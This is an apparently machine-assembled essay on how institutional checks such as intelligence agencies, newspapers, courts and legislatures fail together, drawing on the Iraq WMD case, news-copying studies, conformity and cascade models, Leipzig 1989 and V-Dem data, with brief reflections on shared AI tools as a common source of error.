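Analysts also built judgements on top of one another. They saw a type of tanker truck in satellite pictures of ammunition depots and inferred that the trucks carried chemical weapons. From this they inferred that Iraq had issued the weapons to its army, and so must have resumed production. If each of three such steps has an 80 per cent chance of being right when the one before it is right, the last conclusion has about a 51 per cent chance (0.8³), but anyone who forgets the earlier doubts will still put it at 80 per cent. The analysts also believed that the trucks became busier in the spring of 2002, but the apparent increase may have arisen only because American satellites had started photographing more of the sites.

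The error spread from one kind of weapon to another. A senior chemical weapons analyst told the WMD Commission that he and his colleagues had been coming to think that Iraq did not have much of a chemical weapons programme. Reports about biological weapons from the informant Curveball made them more confident that Iraq had chemical weapons, because they reasoned that a country hiding one kind was probably hiding the other.

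Allied intelligence services exchanged reports without saying who their informants were, so several could rely on the same person and each mistake the others' views for independent support. The commission gives this sharing as one reason Western services seemed unanimous.

### Were the analysts under pressure?

The commission found no evidence that political pressure changed any judgement. Every analyst its staff questioned denied it, and the CIA's own ombudsman had reached the same conclusion. But some of what people told the commission seems to conflict with that finding. Analysts at the CIA's weapons centre said that managers rewarded work that fitted the consensus and discouraged work that did not. A Department of Energy analyst admitted that his department "didn't want to come out before the war" and say that Iraq was not rebuilding its programme. The department had rejected the tubes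 as evidence but still agreed that Iraq was rebuilding the programme, partly because of a report that Iraq had sought uranium from Niger. No other agency gave that report much weight, and it proved to be based on forged documents.

The commissioners were not authorised to investigate how policymakers used the intelligence, so their finding leaves open whether the administration exaggerated what analysts told it. Paul Pillar, the senior intelligence officer for the Middle East at the time, argued in Foreign Affairs in 2006 that the administration had decided on war first and then looked for intelligence to support it. He thought policymakers can bend analysis by repeatedly asking about one threat, even if they never order a particular answer. In 2008 a majority of the Senate Intelligence Committee concluded that the administration's statements about nuclear weapons had generally matched the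 agencies' estimates but left out disagreements among the agencies.

Political pressure alone is unlikely to explain the failure, because services that did not answer to the White House also believed that Iraq had the weapons. Shared reports explain some of that agreement, and Iraq's behaviour explains more. Saddam Hussein obstructed inspectors, and only a handful of his advisers knew about some of his decisions to stop weapons work and destroy stocks. Even agencies that shared no reports might well have made the same guess. This fits the graded-difficulty model from the first section, in which some questions are hard for every check at once. The attacks of September 2001 probably affected the judgment mainly by lowering the standard of proof, because missing a real threat then seemed much worse than reporting a false one.

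### Where the checks came apart

Some people got parts of it right before the war. The State Department's intelligence bureau was the only agency to dissent from the judgement that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme, and in October 2002 it told the other agencies that it doubted the Niger documents. CIA analysts did not obtain copies for several months. When the IAEA received the documents in early 2003, it saw at once that they were forged. One referred to a meeting on "Wednesday, July 7, 2000", which was a Friday. The IAEA announced the forgery about two weeks before the invasion, but this did not stop the war.

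Most of the disagreement arose where more than one institution could examine the evidence for itself.

| Claim in 2002 | Main evidence | Who could examine it | Who disagreed before the war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear programme | Seized aluminium tubes | CIA, Department of Energy, IAEA | Energy and the IAEA (on the tubes), State Department (on the tubes and the programme) |
| Uranium from Niger | Foreign reports, later the documents | State Department, then the CIA and IAEA | State Department, IAEA |
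| Biological weapons | Curveball | One foreign service | No agency, though some CIA officers objected internally |
| Chemical weapons | Satellite pictures of trucks | American image analysts | No agency formally |

The pattern is suggestive but imperfect, because the army's experts could also examine the tubes and still got them wrong. Access to the evidence helps only if someone examines it without having already decided what it shows.

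Opposition to the war is a poor measure of independent judgment about Iraq's weapons. Many of the 133 representatives and 23 senators who voted against the war accepted that Iraq had weapons. Kennedy, who voted no, had said two weeks earlier that Iraq was seeking and developing them. Much of the foreign opposition also accepted that Iraq had them. American networks commonly reported objections from France and other governments. But Good Authority's *Was There Bias in Media Coverage of the March to War* (2008) describes an earlier version of the Hayes and Guardino study, in which Saddam Hussein and foreign leaders supplied most of the anti-war case on television, and few Americans were likely to trust Saddam about his own weapons.

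Leading Democrats mounted little visible opposition to the invasion, yet fewer than half of Democrats supported it in many polls, while more than 90 per cent of Republicans did. In *Influence from Abroad*, Hayes and Guardino argue that Democrats and independents who were already inclined against the war took their arguments from foreign officials quoted by the networks. If so, the public heard some dissent from abroad when its own politicians offered little.

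The institutions corrected themselves fairly quickly, at least on the facts. In May 2004 the editors of The New York Times admitted that some of their coverage had lacked rigour. They said Iraqi exiles had given reporters false stories, which officials then confirmed, and that the exiles had misled some of those officials too. The Washington Post published its own critical account that August. The Senate Intelligence Committee had reported in July, according to the Los Angeles Times' *What other inquiries found*, that the agencies' main judgements were overstated or unsupported and that "groupthink" had kept analysts from considering that Iraq might have disarmed. Butler reported within days of the committee, and the presidential commission less than nine months after it.

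Institutions were slower to correct errors when their reputations were at stake. CIA analysts who had gone to Iraq concluded by October 2003 that Curveball was lying, but the agency did not withdraw his reports until May 2004. By March 2005 it had not published a reassessment of the aluminum tubes. Britain's main inquiry into the decision to go to war, led by Sir John Chilcot, reported in 2016.

### What a shared AI tool would resemble

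A widely used AI system could mislead several institutions at once, as Curveball did. Suppose a judge's clerk, a committee staffer and a reporter each ask the same model whether a document is genuine, get the same wrong answer, and present it as their own research. Each then finds that the other two agree. Nobody has lied, but all three institutions are relying on one source, like the allied services that exchanged reports without naming their informants. They are better placed in one respect than the CIA, which could not question Curveball until March 2004, because they can find out which model the others use and question it themselves. But the model may repeat its mistake, and a user who doesn't realise this will take the repetition for corroboration.

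The assumption that analysts carried over from 1991 is a closer parallel to AI, because it influenced people who had good evidence. Analysts at the State Department and the CIA both knew about the tubes but interpreted them differently. If both agencies had relied on the same AI model to weigh the evidence, that disagreement might have disappeared, even though they would still have signed the estimate as separate agencies. Officials who used a model to summarise summaries could also reproduce the layering, losing a caveat at each stage, although people did this without AI in 2002.

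The political climate is the weakest parallel between the Iraq case and AI, because a model can't be denied a promotion. But an official who wants a particular answer can keep rephrasing the question until he gets it, and Pillar's complaint about the White House was largely about the questions it asked.

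## How alike is news coverage without AI?

Competition should protect the public from mistakes like the ones newspapers made about Iraq, but only if rivals look in different places, ask different people or interpret the answers differently. Then they can embarrass an editor who prints a false claim, or find a scandal that his newspaper misses.

News outlets can resemble one another in the topics they choose, the facts they report and their framing, meaning whose views they treat as worth hearing. These similarities do different amounts of damage. If ten newspapers all report that a minister took a bribe, they share a topic and the check has worked. If all ten take the minister's denial from the same press release, they share a fact that may be false. If all ten ask only how the affair will hurt his party in the polls, they share a frame, and none of them asks where the money went.

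### Why rivals publish the same things

Timothy Crouse described one cause of similar coverage in *The Boys on the Bus* (1973), his book about the reporters who covered the 1972 American presidential campaign. They travelled and ate together for months and heard the same speeches. Many took their cue from Walter Mears of the Associated Press (AP), a news agency that sells its reports to other outlets. After one debate, reporters called out to ask Mears what the lead, or opening point of the story, was. They asked because their editors would see the AP version and want to know why theirs was different. This habit, known as pack journalism, makes it safer for reporters to share a mistake than to be the only one who gets the story right.

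Few outlets can afford a correspondent in every capital, so most subscribe to agencies such as AP, Reuters and Agence France-Presse (AFP) and reprint their reports. *Sampling the News Producers* (2018) maps near-exact copying between news sites and finds that well-known outlets copy mainly from AP, while conspiracy sites copy from one another. Agencies also borrow from each other. *Rewrite the News* (2026) identifies sentences in reports by STA, the Slovenian press agency, that match earlier ones from foreign agencies. Most of these sentences appear in the middle of STA's articles, while the openings are largely original, so comparing only the openings would underestimate the borrowing.

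Newspapers used to learn what stories their rivals had only when they appeared in print. The communications scholar Pablo Boczkowski studied two Argentine newspapers, Clarín and La Nación, between 2005 and 2007 for his book *News at Work* (2010). According to Nieman Lab's *The news we get is McDonald’s* (2010), each had an employee who spent all day in the newsroom monitoring rival websites, agency feeds and radio transcripts, and messaging updates to reporters. The papers expected reporters to produce six to eight stories a day. It was risky to miss a rival's story but safe to repeat it. Because the study covers only two newspapers, it is better evidence of how imitation happens than of how common it is. A later case suggests that imitation can be extensive. In April 2020, 102 Argentine outlets published the same Clarín item about the country's president almost unchanged.

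The internet could make news coverage either more alike or more varied, according to Powers and Benson's *Is the Internet Homogenizing or Diversifying the News?* (2014). Outlets can constantly monitor one another, which encourages copying. But outlets that used to serve separate places now compete directly, which gives some of them a reason to offer something different.

### How much do outlets copy?

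Cagé, Hervé and Viaud (2017), in *The Production of Information in an Online World*, collected everything that 86 French news outlets and the French service of Reuters published online in 2013, about 2.5 million documents. A program grouped articles about the same event by comparing the words they used. The researchers kept groups of more than ten articles from at least two outlets, leaving 25,215 events. A second program compared each article with all earlier coverage of the same event. It searched for identical runs of five words and counted a passage as copied if at least 100 characters matched.

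In these articles, 32.6 per cent of the text was original, so each original passage appeared about three times on average. Half the articles were no more than 14 per cent original. Much of the copied text came from news agencies, which let subscribers reprint it. Besides agency text, the average article took about 16 per cent of its text from competitors, and only 3.4 per cent of articles named the competitor they had copied. A reader who finds the same claim in three newspapers therefore has little way of knowing whether more than one reporter checked it.

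Stories also spread too fast for much checking. A second outlet published the story within 22 minutes in half the cases, and within about four minutes in a quarter. Some outlets post agency reports automatically. The quickest articles were about 26 per cent original, compared with about 40 per cent for the slowest.

The program could not detect paraphrase, so these figures understate how much the outlets borrowed from one another. But they overstate borrowing across the news as a whole, because the 32.6 per cent figure for original text covers only events that several outlets reported, which account for 40 per cent of all the text. If everything else was original, original text made up 73 per cent of what the outlets published. Two thirds of the articles outside these events came from local newspapers, often on matters that no other outlet covered. These articles make the news more varied,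 but they don't help much against a corrupt mayor if the only local paper leaves him alone, because no other outlet is investigating him.

Two other measurements also suggest that outlets often repeated each other before AI. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (2026) covers a random sample of 200,000 English-language articles from 6,877 outlets, published between 2017 and 2019. About 19 per cent had a near-duplicate from another outlet in the sample. The true share must be higher, because some copies will have fallen outside the sample. *NewsDeps* (2019) cites a 2010 study in which more than 80 per cent of articles on a topic added no information to what other outlets had already published.

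Copying doesn't necessarily make the press a worse check on power. If one newspaper exposes a bribe and nine others copy the story, the nine add no evidence, but they make the bribe harder to ignore. All ten miss it only if nobody finds it, and copying published stories can't cause that. Copying does harm when the story is false, because ten newspapers then print the same mistake. It can also remove qualifications, since rivals reproduced on average only about a quarter of any French article they copied.

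The greater danger is that copying makes investigation unprofitable, so nobody looks for the bribe. The French evidence on this is fairly reassuring. People shared an article about 40 per cent more often on Facebook when it was 50 percentage points more original. Cagé and colleagues estimate that original text attracted between 45 and 61 per cent of readers' attention, well above its share of the text. Readers therefore seem to reward originality somewhat, even if the journalists in Boczkowski's newsrooms had little to fear from repetition. But Facebook shares don't pay a reporter to spend six months on one story, and only 1.3 per cent of the French events began with an investigation, which is about 330 in a year, or fewer than four for each outlet.

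Of the events, 84.5 per cent began with information that was already public, such as a government announcement, a company statement or a football match. Outlets can easily cover the same event without copying each other, because whoever makes the announcement chooses the topic for all of them.

### Whose views get into the news?

Reporters working without AI can still produce the same story if they all call the same officials. Bennett (1990), in *Toward a Theory of Press-State Relations in the United States*, proposed that journalists "index" the news, meaning they include roughly the range of views that influential politicians are voicing at the time. Critics would then be covered while politicians disagree, and mostly disappear from the news when the politicians stop disagreeing.

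Bennett tested this on The New York Times's coverage of Nicaragua, where the Reagan administration was backing rebels known as the contras against a left-wing government. Two coders went through summaries of 2,148 articles and editorials from January 1983 to October 1986 and recorded who expressed an opinion on the policy and which side they took. Of the 889 opinions in news stories, 604 came from American officials and 139 from other Americans. Bennett then divided the years into 17 periods. In periods when the news pages reported more opposition from officials, nearly all of them in Congress, the opinion pages also tended to publish more opposition. The correlation was 0.63 or 0.76, depending on how he counted.

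What happened in 1986 makes it less likely that both were simply responding to events. That spring the White House ran a campaign accusing vulnerable members of the House of Representatives of being soft on communism, and in June the House reversed itself and approved military aid to the contras. Congressional opposition fell from 19 per cent of the opinions in the paper to 5 per cent. Opposition on the opinion pages fell to the bottom of its earlier range, although three regular columnists kept criticising the policy and almost 60 per cent of the public opposed it in polls. The newspaper's coverage changed without anyone having to order it. When Bennett challenged the NBC anchor Tom Brokaw about fading coverage of El Salvador, Brokaw asked what the media were supposed to do after Congress fell silent.

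Zaller and Chiu (1999), in *Government's Little Helper*, noted that Bennett had measured opinion in Congress using the same newspaper whose independence he was testing. They instead compared votes and speeches in the official record with coverage in Time and Newsweek of 35 foreign crises between 1945 and 1991. The correlation between the hawkishness of Congress and that of the magazines was again 0.63. It was about as strong in crises where shared American values gave no obvious answer, such as President Truman's dismissal of General MacArthur, so a common culture probably doesn't explain the correlation. Zaller and Chiu could not rule out that some politicians were following the press. Silence in Congress may also have reduced the amount of coverage. Congress took no position on the Soviet takeover of Poland in 1945, and the two magazines gave it six paragraphs between them.

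In seven crises of the 1990s, the relationship between opinion in Congress and the magazines' coverage was only about a fifth as strong. Looking back, Zaller and Chiu found that it had always been weak unless the enemy was communist. Before the invasion of Haiti in 1994, Congress leaned heavily one way, but the magazines did not follow. In 1992, with Congress out of session, both magazines criticised the decision to send troops to Somalia and described the problems that later defeated the mission. The magazines were sometimes independent during the Cold War too. They became less hawkish after military setbacks, even after accounting for opinion in Congress.

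The 0.63 figure links two different kinds of check, which no count of copied text can do, but it doesn't measure whether they fail together, because a hawkish magazine may be right. It also suggests how party loyalty in Congress could affect news coverage. Under unified government the minority party will still object, but Bennett thought journalists gave most weight to politicians who could affect the outcome, and the minority often can't. The press may then go quiet at the same time as Congress, even if most reporters dislike the president.

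### Where outlets differ

Newspapers do differ in their politics. The economists Matthew Gentzkow and Jesse Shapiro measured this by counting how often each newspaper used phrases that politicians of one party prefer, such as "personal accounts" for the partial privatisation of Social Security, the American state pension (Marginal Revolution, *Is “media bias” just good business?*, 2006). Their paper *What Drives Media Slant?* (2010) found that readers prefer news that agrees with them and that these preferences account for about 20 per cent of the variation in slant, far more than the identity of a newspaper's owner does.

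If readers' politics shape slant, a country with divided readers will keep some newspapers that want to expose each party's wrongdoing. This resembles the two-bloc pattern among judges and legislators. Common ownership looks less worrying than one might expect, although the evidence is mixed. HackerNoon's repost of an academic paper, *Are the Effects of Contagious Media Slant Driven by Supply or Demand*, cites other research in which owners do influence content. An owner who has not imposed an editorial line on his newspapers could still do so later.

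A more important limitation here is that the method places newspapers on a line between congressional Republicans and congressional Democrats, so it can't detect a view that neither party holds. Two newspapers can be far apart on that line and still ignore the same abuse because it suits both parties. Differences in slant therefore protect against partisan blind spots but do little about the shared ones that Bennett described.

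Some outlets work independently. In the French data, Le Monde Diplomatique and a few other small publications copied less than 1 per cent of their text from competitors and took almost nothing from agencies. But other outlets rarely used them as a source, and Le Monde Diplomatique's website had about 28,000 visits a day, compared with 2.9 million for Le Monde. Such independent reporting does little to check power unless someone with a larger audience picks it up.

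Larger outlets can be slow to follow a story that another outlet has broken. In 1972 The Washington Post linked the Watergate burglary to Richard Nixon's campaign, but most White House reporters did not pursue the story, and Nixon won 49 states that November. Bennett argues that the rest of the press began covering the scandal in earnest only when Congress took it up. Late in 2012 Mediapart, a French subscription website, reported that the budget minister, Jérôme Cahuzac, had hidden money in an undeclared Swiss account. Some prominent journalists publicly doubted the report, but prosecutors opened an investigation and he resigned. Cagé and colleagues found that other outlets took longest to follow a story when an online-only outlet had broken it. They suggest that established outlets may trust such sites less or find their stories less interesting.

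In both cases the check worked because a few reporters looked where others had not. Their rivals ignored the stories at first, which delayed the consequences but did not prevent them. If those reporters had taken their leads from the same place as everybody else, they might not have found the stories at all.

### The baseline before AI

All these measurements come from before newsrooms used generative AI. Outlets that covered the same event already shared most of their facts, often word for word. If fifteen of them now used one AI model to summarise the same AFP report, they would lose little independence, because they had not been checking the report separately. Outlets also chose similar topics when covering national stories that governments and companies announce, but much less so in local news. They framed stories similarly where leading politicians agreed, at least during the Cold War,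 and less so afterwards.

Newspapers differed much more in their partisan interpretation and original investigation. Those with different readers interpreted the same events differently, and a few reporters pursued stories that the rest did not. These differences gave the press most of its remaining value as a set of separate checks, so AI would do more damage by making newspapers interpret evidence alike, or look for it in the same places, than by speeding up copying. Nobody has measured how often every outlet missed the same abuse, because most of those abuses are still unknown.

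Comparing this baseline with newsrooms that use AI will be hard, because the usual way to detect copies is to match text. The detector in *Copies Are Not Confirmations* caught 92 per cent of lightly edited reprints, but none of the rewrites when three language models each rewrote the same 200 articles. A study that relied on such a detector would show a rise in original news even if every outlet were still publishing the same agency report in AI-rewritten form.

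## When fear makes people conform, how fast can checks recover?

The journalists in Boczkowski's newsrooms copied their rivals to avoid missing a story. Under a harsher government, editors, judges and auditors may conform because they could lose their jobs or their freedom. The two cases look alike to an outsider because several institutions give the same answer in both. But people who conform out of fear may still know the right answer. If so, their institutions could resume checking power once the danger passes. A correlation that ends quickly does less harm than an equally strong one that lasts, so the speed of recovery matters as much as the strength of the correlation.

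### Hidden opinions

In *Sparks and prairie fires* (1989), the economist Timur Kuran distinguishes the private preference a person would express in a secret ballot from the public preference he expresses to others. His book *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995), as quoted in Econlib's *The Prevalence of Preference Falsification*, defines preference falsification as choosing a public preference that differs from the private one.

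In Kuran's model a person weighs what he gains by siding with each camp against the discomfort of misrepresenting himself. Let *x* be how strongly he privately favours the opposition, from 0 to 1, and let *S* be the share of people he expects to support it publicly. He sides with the opposition when

F(S) + N(x) > f(1 − S) + N(1 − x)

Here *F* is the social reward for siding with the opposition, *f* is the social reward for siding with the government, and *N* is the satisfaction of saying what one believes. Each social reward grows with the size of its camp. The person's effect on the outcome doesn't appear, because one person among millions has almost no effect. Those who dislike the government most will therefore switch sides first, and even they may keep quiet while the opposition looks small.

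In one of Kuran's examples the government starts with unanimous public support. If people expect less than 20 per cent of the population to back the opposition, its support falls back to zero. If they expect more, the most discontented switch sides and others follow until everyone backs the opposition. In a variant where a fifth of the population wants the opposition's programme as strongly as possible, everyone still praises the government, so discontent alone doesn't start the shift. Kuran also weights people by influence, so that a lieutenant in the capital counts for more than a peasant in a remote region. A few senior judges or editors who spoke out might therefore matter more than a large crowd.

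Kuran's main evidence is that the Iranian Revolution came as a surprise. In September 1977 the CIA judged the Shah's position very secure, but he fled 16 months later. Ayatollah Khomeini, who led the revolution from exile, told close associates in the spring of 1978 that the Shah would manage to suppress the unrest. That December, Khomeini's lieutenants were still looking for a country that would take him when his French visa ran out. The revolution would have been surprising if Iranians had been hiding their opposition to the Shah, but also if they had turned against him during 1978, so we can't tell from the surprise alone which happened.

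### One person in a hundred

*Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (Granovetter, 1978) shows how little it takes to start or stop such a chain. A person's threshold is the number of others who must act before that person will. Suppose a hundred people have thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, which brings in the person with threshold 1, then the person with threshold 2, until all hundred riot. If the person with threshold 1 had a threshold of 2 instead, the first person would still break a window, but nobody would join, because everyone else would need to see at least two rioters first.

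The average threshold has risen only from 49.50 to 49.51, yet one crowd looks like a hundred radicals and the other like one vandal among law-abiding citizens. Granovetter therefore warns that we can't infer what individuals want from what a group does.

The same arithmetic applies to checks on power. Suppose a court, a newspaper, an auditor and a parliamentary committee all know of an abuse, and their thresholds for denouncing it are 0, 1, 2 and 3 others having done so. All four will denounce it. If the government threatens the newspaper enough to raise its threshold to 2, only the court will. If the government also raises the court's threshold to 1, all four checks fail together even though they know of the abuse, and the court would speak if any of the others did.

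Real people don't follow these thresholds exactly. Macy and Evtushenko (2020) found that a small amount of randomness in individual behaviour can make the outcome less sensitive to such changes. In Granovetter's second crowd, for example, if any one bystander throws a stone by mistake, there are two rioters, which is enough for the people with threshold 2 to join, and then everyone else does. A government that relies on fear therefore has to prevent accidental acts of defiance as well as deliberate ones.

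### Following other people's evidence

People can also conform when nobody threatens them. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) defines an informational cascade as a situation in which it makes sense for someone to copy earlier choices regardless of their own evidence.

Suppose people in a queue are deciding in turn whether to adopt something. Each has a private clue that is right three times in four, and sees what the people ahead chose but not their clues. The first person follows his clue. The second does the same if his clue agrees with the first person's choice, and tosses a coin if it doesn't. If the first two make the same choice, the third should copy them even if his clue points the other way. The fourth person then learns nothing new from the third's choice, so he copies too, and so does everyone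 after him.

By their formulas, a long queue, even one of a thousand people, settles on the wrong choice about 19 per cent of the time. One person acting alone would be wrong 25 per cent of the time, but three people who pooled their clues and followed the majority would do better than the queue, with an error rate of about 16 per cent.

But a cascade is easy to break. However many people have joined, it depends on the clues of one or two people at the front, so a public clue weaker than any individual's private one can make the next person use his own judgement again. In a queue of a thousand, an average of ten public clues raises the chance of ending up right from 81 to 98 per cent. Conformity under threat usually becomes harder to break as more people join, according to Bikhchandani and colleagues, and small shocks break it only if people happen to be near the tipping point.

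An easily broken cascade can still last a long time if no new information arrives. Iowa farmers in the 1930s took nine years on average to plant hybrid corn after first hearing of it, which may have been a cascade of refusals. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2024) reviews thirty years of later research and still lists among the main findings that mass behaviour is fragile and that cascades can stop people learning anything from one another. The 1992 paper suggests getting a second medical opinion without telling the second doctor what the first one thought. A court could protect itself similarly by reading an auditor's evidence before his conclusion.

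### Leipzig, 1953 to 1991

In East Germany, fear lasted for decades and then gave way within weeks. In June 1953, half a million people joined a revolt, which the regime put down by force (Lohmann 1997, *Why Did the East Germans Rebel?*). The government admitted to 25 deaths, but archives opened after German unification suggest that hundreds may have died. There were no more mass demonstrations for 36 years.

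Churches were one of the few places in East Germany where people could complain. Berliner Zeitung (2025) reports that church leaders had come to terms with the state but gave room to environmental and peace groups, including some with no religious purpose. St Nicholas Church in Leipzig had held prayers for peace every Monday since the early 1980s. On 4 September 1989 about 1,200 people gathered there with banners, according to Deutschlandmuseum's *The SED hates Mondays!*, and from 25 September crowds marched through the city on thirteen consecutive Mondays. More than 300,000 people came on 6 November. Turnout doubled about every eight days between 4 September and 6 November. The Berlin Wall fell that week, and by October 1990 the country no longer existed.

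Lohmann (1994), in *The Dynamics of Informational Cascades*, followed all 42 Monday demonstrations in Leipzig between 1989 and 1991, which came in five cycles. She interprets them as a cascade that made public what many people had privately known about the regime. In her view, the regime could not survive once everyone saw how widely others shared their view, and later demonstrations shrank because they had less to reveal. People watching from their windows learned something from each march that they could not have learned from the newspapers. In the queue of imitators, by contrast, each person's choice conceals what he knows.

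Fear seems to have fallen as the crowds grew. Dale's *Who were 'the people'?* quotes a demonstrator who recalled walking into the crowd alone, shouting, seeing the police and feeling no fear. But the danger had also changed. Soviet troops had helped crush the 1953 revolt, whereas in 1989 Mikhail Gorbachev was reforming the Soviet Union and thousands of East Germans were leaving for the West. On 9 October, many demonstrators expected the police to shoot, but about 70,000 people marched, by the usual estimate, and the police held back. Once conditions allowed the recovery to begin, 36 years after the revolt, it took about ten weeks.

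### Does private judgement survive?

Conformity caused by fear may be reversible because fear changes what people say but not what they think. Leipzig supports this argument, but less strongly than it seems to.

Hidden dissent may never surface even if it survives. Lohmann illustrates this with ten people who all want a change of regime, which will happen if at least three revolt. The risk to each person varies, and each revolts only if the chance of tipping the result is worth the risk. They can settle into different patterns. In one, nobody revolts because nobody expects anyone else to, and the regime lasts for ever. In another, each revolts with a probability of 0.28, which gives a 57 per cent chance that the regime falls. The difference comes from what they expect of one another, since their opinions are the same in both patterns.

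The well-known examples are also a biased sample, because we learn that people were hiding their opinions mainly when they stop. Kuran cites the economist Gordon Tullock's observation that very inefficient regimes, such as those in Albania and North Korea, survive as long as the ruling elite stays united. Albania's regime fell within three years after Kuran published the remark, but North Korea's has not fallen.

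Evidence about private opinion is hard to get even afterwards. In a late 1990 survey, 1,300 Leipzig residents reported what they had thought during the protests, but by then they knew the protests had worked. Lohmann calls the potential for hindsight bias "mind-boggling". Anonymous polls taken beforehand are better evidence, and those run by East Germany's Central Institute for Youth Research showed young people's attachment to the state falling steeply in its last years. If those polls were accurate, some of the earlier support was sincere, and the private views that came out in 1989 were partly new.

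Kuran's 1989 model takes private preferences as given, but in *The Unthinkable and the Unthought*, Kuran (1993) argues that views people are afraid to voice can disappear even from private thought. Within a generation, people base many of their judgements on what others appear to believe, so a view that nobody voices loses private support too. Later generations seldom question what their elders treated as settled. Kuran distinguishes hard beliefs, which rest on a person's own observation and analysis, from soft beliefs, which rest only on the apparent agreement of others. Living Economics' summary of the theory, *Private Truths and Public Lies*, gives the example of someone who has never heard that caste offends equality and so may never think of it.

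On this account, fear does its most lasting damage to soft beliefs. A judge who has read the file will remember what was in it long after he signs a dishonest verdict. His successor, who has only seen that courts never rule against the ministry, may sincerely believe that the ministry obeys the law. A check can therefore recover quickly after five years of fear but slowly after fifty, even if the threats stop equally suddenly in both cases.

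The end of an enforced agreement does not always restore independent institutions. In Kuran's 20 per cent example, everyone moves from praising the government to praising the opposition, so public opinion is as unanimous as before. He notes that revolutionary regimes regularly turn to repression, partly because their leaders remember how quickly their predecessors' support collapsed. The revolution in Iran did not restore independent courts, and East Germans gained working courts and a free press partly by joining a country that already had them.

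### When nobody formed a judgement

Recovery from fear depends on people having private opinions to return to, and officials who leave their judgement to AI may have none. Suppose a judge, an auditor and an editor each asked the same AI system whether a government contract was in order, and accepted its answer that it was without reading the contract. Demonstrations couldn't bring out their hidden doubts, because they would have none. They also wouldn't feel the discomfort of lying that pushes people to speak out in Kuran's model, because they would believe the answer they repeated, even if it was wrong.

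A court can stop using a piece of software far more easily than a population can remove a dictatorship. The contract is still on file, and someone can read it. People who use AI may also disagree with it, and they can say so without fearing prison. If offices adopted a system mainly because others had, their reliance would resemble an informational cascade, and one well-publicised mistake might make many of them reconsider.

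| Why people conform | What they still have in private | What can end it |
|---|---|---|
| Fear | A contrary opinion | Less danger, or proof that others agree |
| Informational cascade | Evidence they did not use | A little public information |
| A view long unspoken | Perhaps nothing | Someone who rediscovers the view |
| Reliance on one AI system | Anything from a full opinion to none | Replacing the system, if its users can still judge |

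The reply is strongest where the evidence remains and somebody has a reason to look at it again. It is weaker where nobody suspects a mistake. By contrast, officials frightened into silence know which decisions are wrong. The reply is also weaker if people lose the ability to judge contracts, or if the replacement makes the same errors. How much weaker it is depends on whether AI's effects on its users persist after they stop using it.

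Kuran's later work also makes it harder to call the missing judgement a difference in kind between AI and fear. People lost opinions through silence and the passing of generations long before AI. AI might cause this loss faster, because an official can skip forming a view on his first day with the system, whereas fear may take decades to produce a colleague with no private view to hide. Recovery could also be faster if the official was trained before the system arrived.

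Fear can also make people defer to AI. Suppose an agency blames officials who turn out to be wrong after overruling an AI system, but not after following it. An official who sees the system make a mistake then has the same reason to keep quiet as the subjects in Kuran's model, though he risks his career rather than his freedom. This would be an ordinary case of preference falsification, and ending the one-sided blame could lead officials to voice their disagreements.

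An agency could find out which situation it is in by asking officials to write down their own view before they see the system's answer. If many of those views differ from the decisions that follow, private judgement has survived and the agency can recover it by changing the incentives. Changing the incentives won't work if officials have no view of their own to write down.

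## Do courts, media and legislatures weaken together when democracies decline?

A government that wants to escape oversight can frighten its judges, but it also has to deal with the legislature, the press and the voters. If the same leader pressures all of them, they should weaken together. The human baseline for checks failing together would then be highest in the countries where people most need those checks to work independently.

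The largest collection of evidence on this comes from Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem), a research project at the University of Gothenburg in Sweden. V-Dem asks academics and other country experts to rate institutions year by year, usually on a scale from 0 to 4, on questions such as how much harassment journalists face and whether the legislature would investigate a president who broke the law. A statistical model then combines the ratings, allowing for some experts being stricter than others. *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) describes ratings of more than 600 attributes of democracy, from over 4,200 contributors, for 202 countries and territories between 1789 and 2025.

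Researchers who use these data distinguish three kinds of accountability. Governments answer to other state bodies, such as courts and legislatures (horizontal accountability), to the media and civil society (diagonal accountability), and to voters (vertical accountability).

### Which checks weaken first?

Sato, Lundstedt and colleagues (2022), in *Institutional Order in Episodes of Autocratization*, looked for the order in which courts, media and legislatures usually weaken. They studied episodes of sustained decline that began in democracies. An episode starts when V-Dem's index of electoral democracy, which runs from 0 to 1, falls by at least 0.01 in a year, and it counts only if the total fall reaches 0.10. It ends when the country becomes an autocracy, when the index has stayed flat for five years, or when it recovers by 0.03 in one year or 0.10 over five. Between 1900 and 2021, 69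 episodes began and ended. Democracy broke down in 62 and survived in seven.

They then compared 31 indicators two at a time. For example, if experts rated the fairness of elections higher than the independence of the high court in more than half the observations, they inferred that elections declined later. Years in which no rating changed count as a single observation, so a slow decline doesn't outweigh a fast one. An indicator's score is the number of others usually rated higher than it minus the number usually rated lower, so a high score means an early decline. The table averages the published figures for each kind of check.

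| Kind of check | Indicators | Average score (episodes ending in breakdown) | Average rating, 0 to 4 (all episodes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other state bodies | 7 | 13.6 | 2.4 |
| Media and civil society | 13 | 3.1 | 2.8 |
| Elections and parties | 11 | −12.3 | 3.4 |

On this evidence, checks by state bodies weaken first, the media and civil society next, and elections last, though the groups overlap. Oversight of the executive comes first, with a score of 23, but harassment of journalists (22) and government censorship (17) come before every indicator for the courts. The right to vote comes last, at −24.

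The order was much the same in the seven countries where democracy survived, except that the legislature's oversight of the executive tended to weaken later. Seven cases are too few to tell whether this delay is why democracy survived.

The order in which institutions weaken also depends on the country and the period. Where democracy was well established, the media and civil society weakened earlier, perhaps because leaders facing strong courts start with easier targets. Since 1994, courts and other state bodies have weakened earlier than they used to, and the media later. Elected leaders caused many of the recent declines, whereas coups and invasions were more common before. Seven of the 69 episodes were German occupations during the two world wars, where a foreign army was the common cause of the declines.

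The newest version of the study, *How Autocratization Unfolds* (Sato, Lundstedt and colleagues, 2025), finds the same order in 63 episodes between 1900 and 2022. It covers an extra year but has fewer episodes, probably because V-Dem recalculates its whole dataset every year, including scores for distant years. An old decline of 0.10 can become 0.09 and no longer count as an episode. Nord and colleagues warn that their own counts for earlier years change for this reason.

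### Did they fall first, or were they always weaker?

The pairwise method compares levels, so the order of decline is less certain than it looks. If experts rate a country's legislature at 2 and its voting rights at 4 for ten years, and then both drop by a point in the same year, the method would still show the legislature declining first. In the table, the checks that seem to weaken first also have the lowest average ratings. An early fall would lower the average too, so we can't tell from the table whether these checks declined earlier or were rated lower all along.

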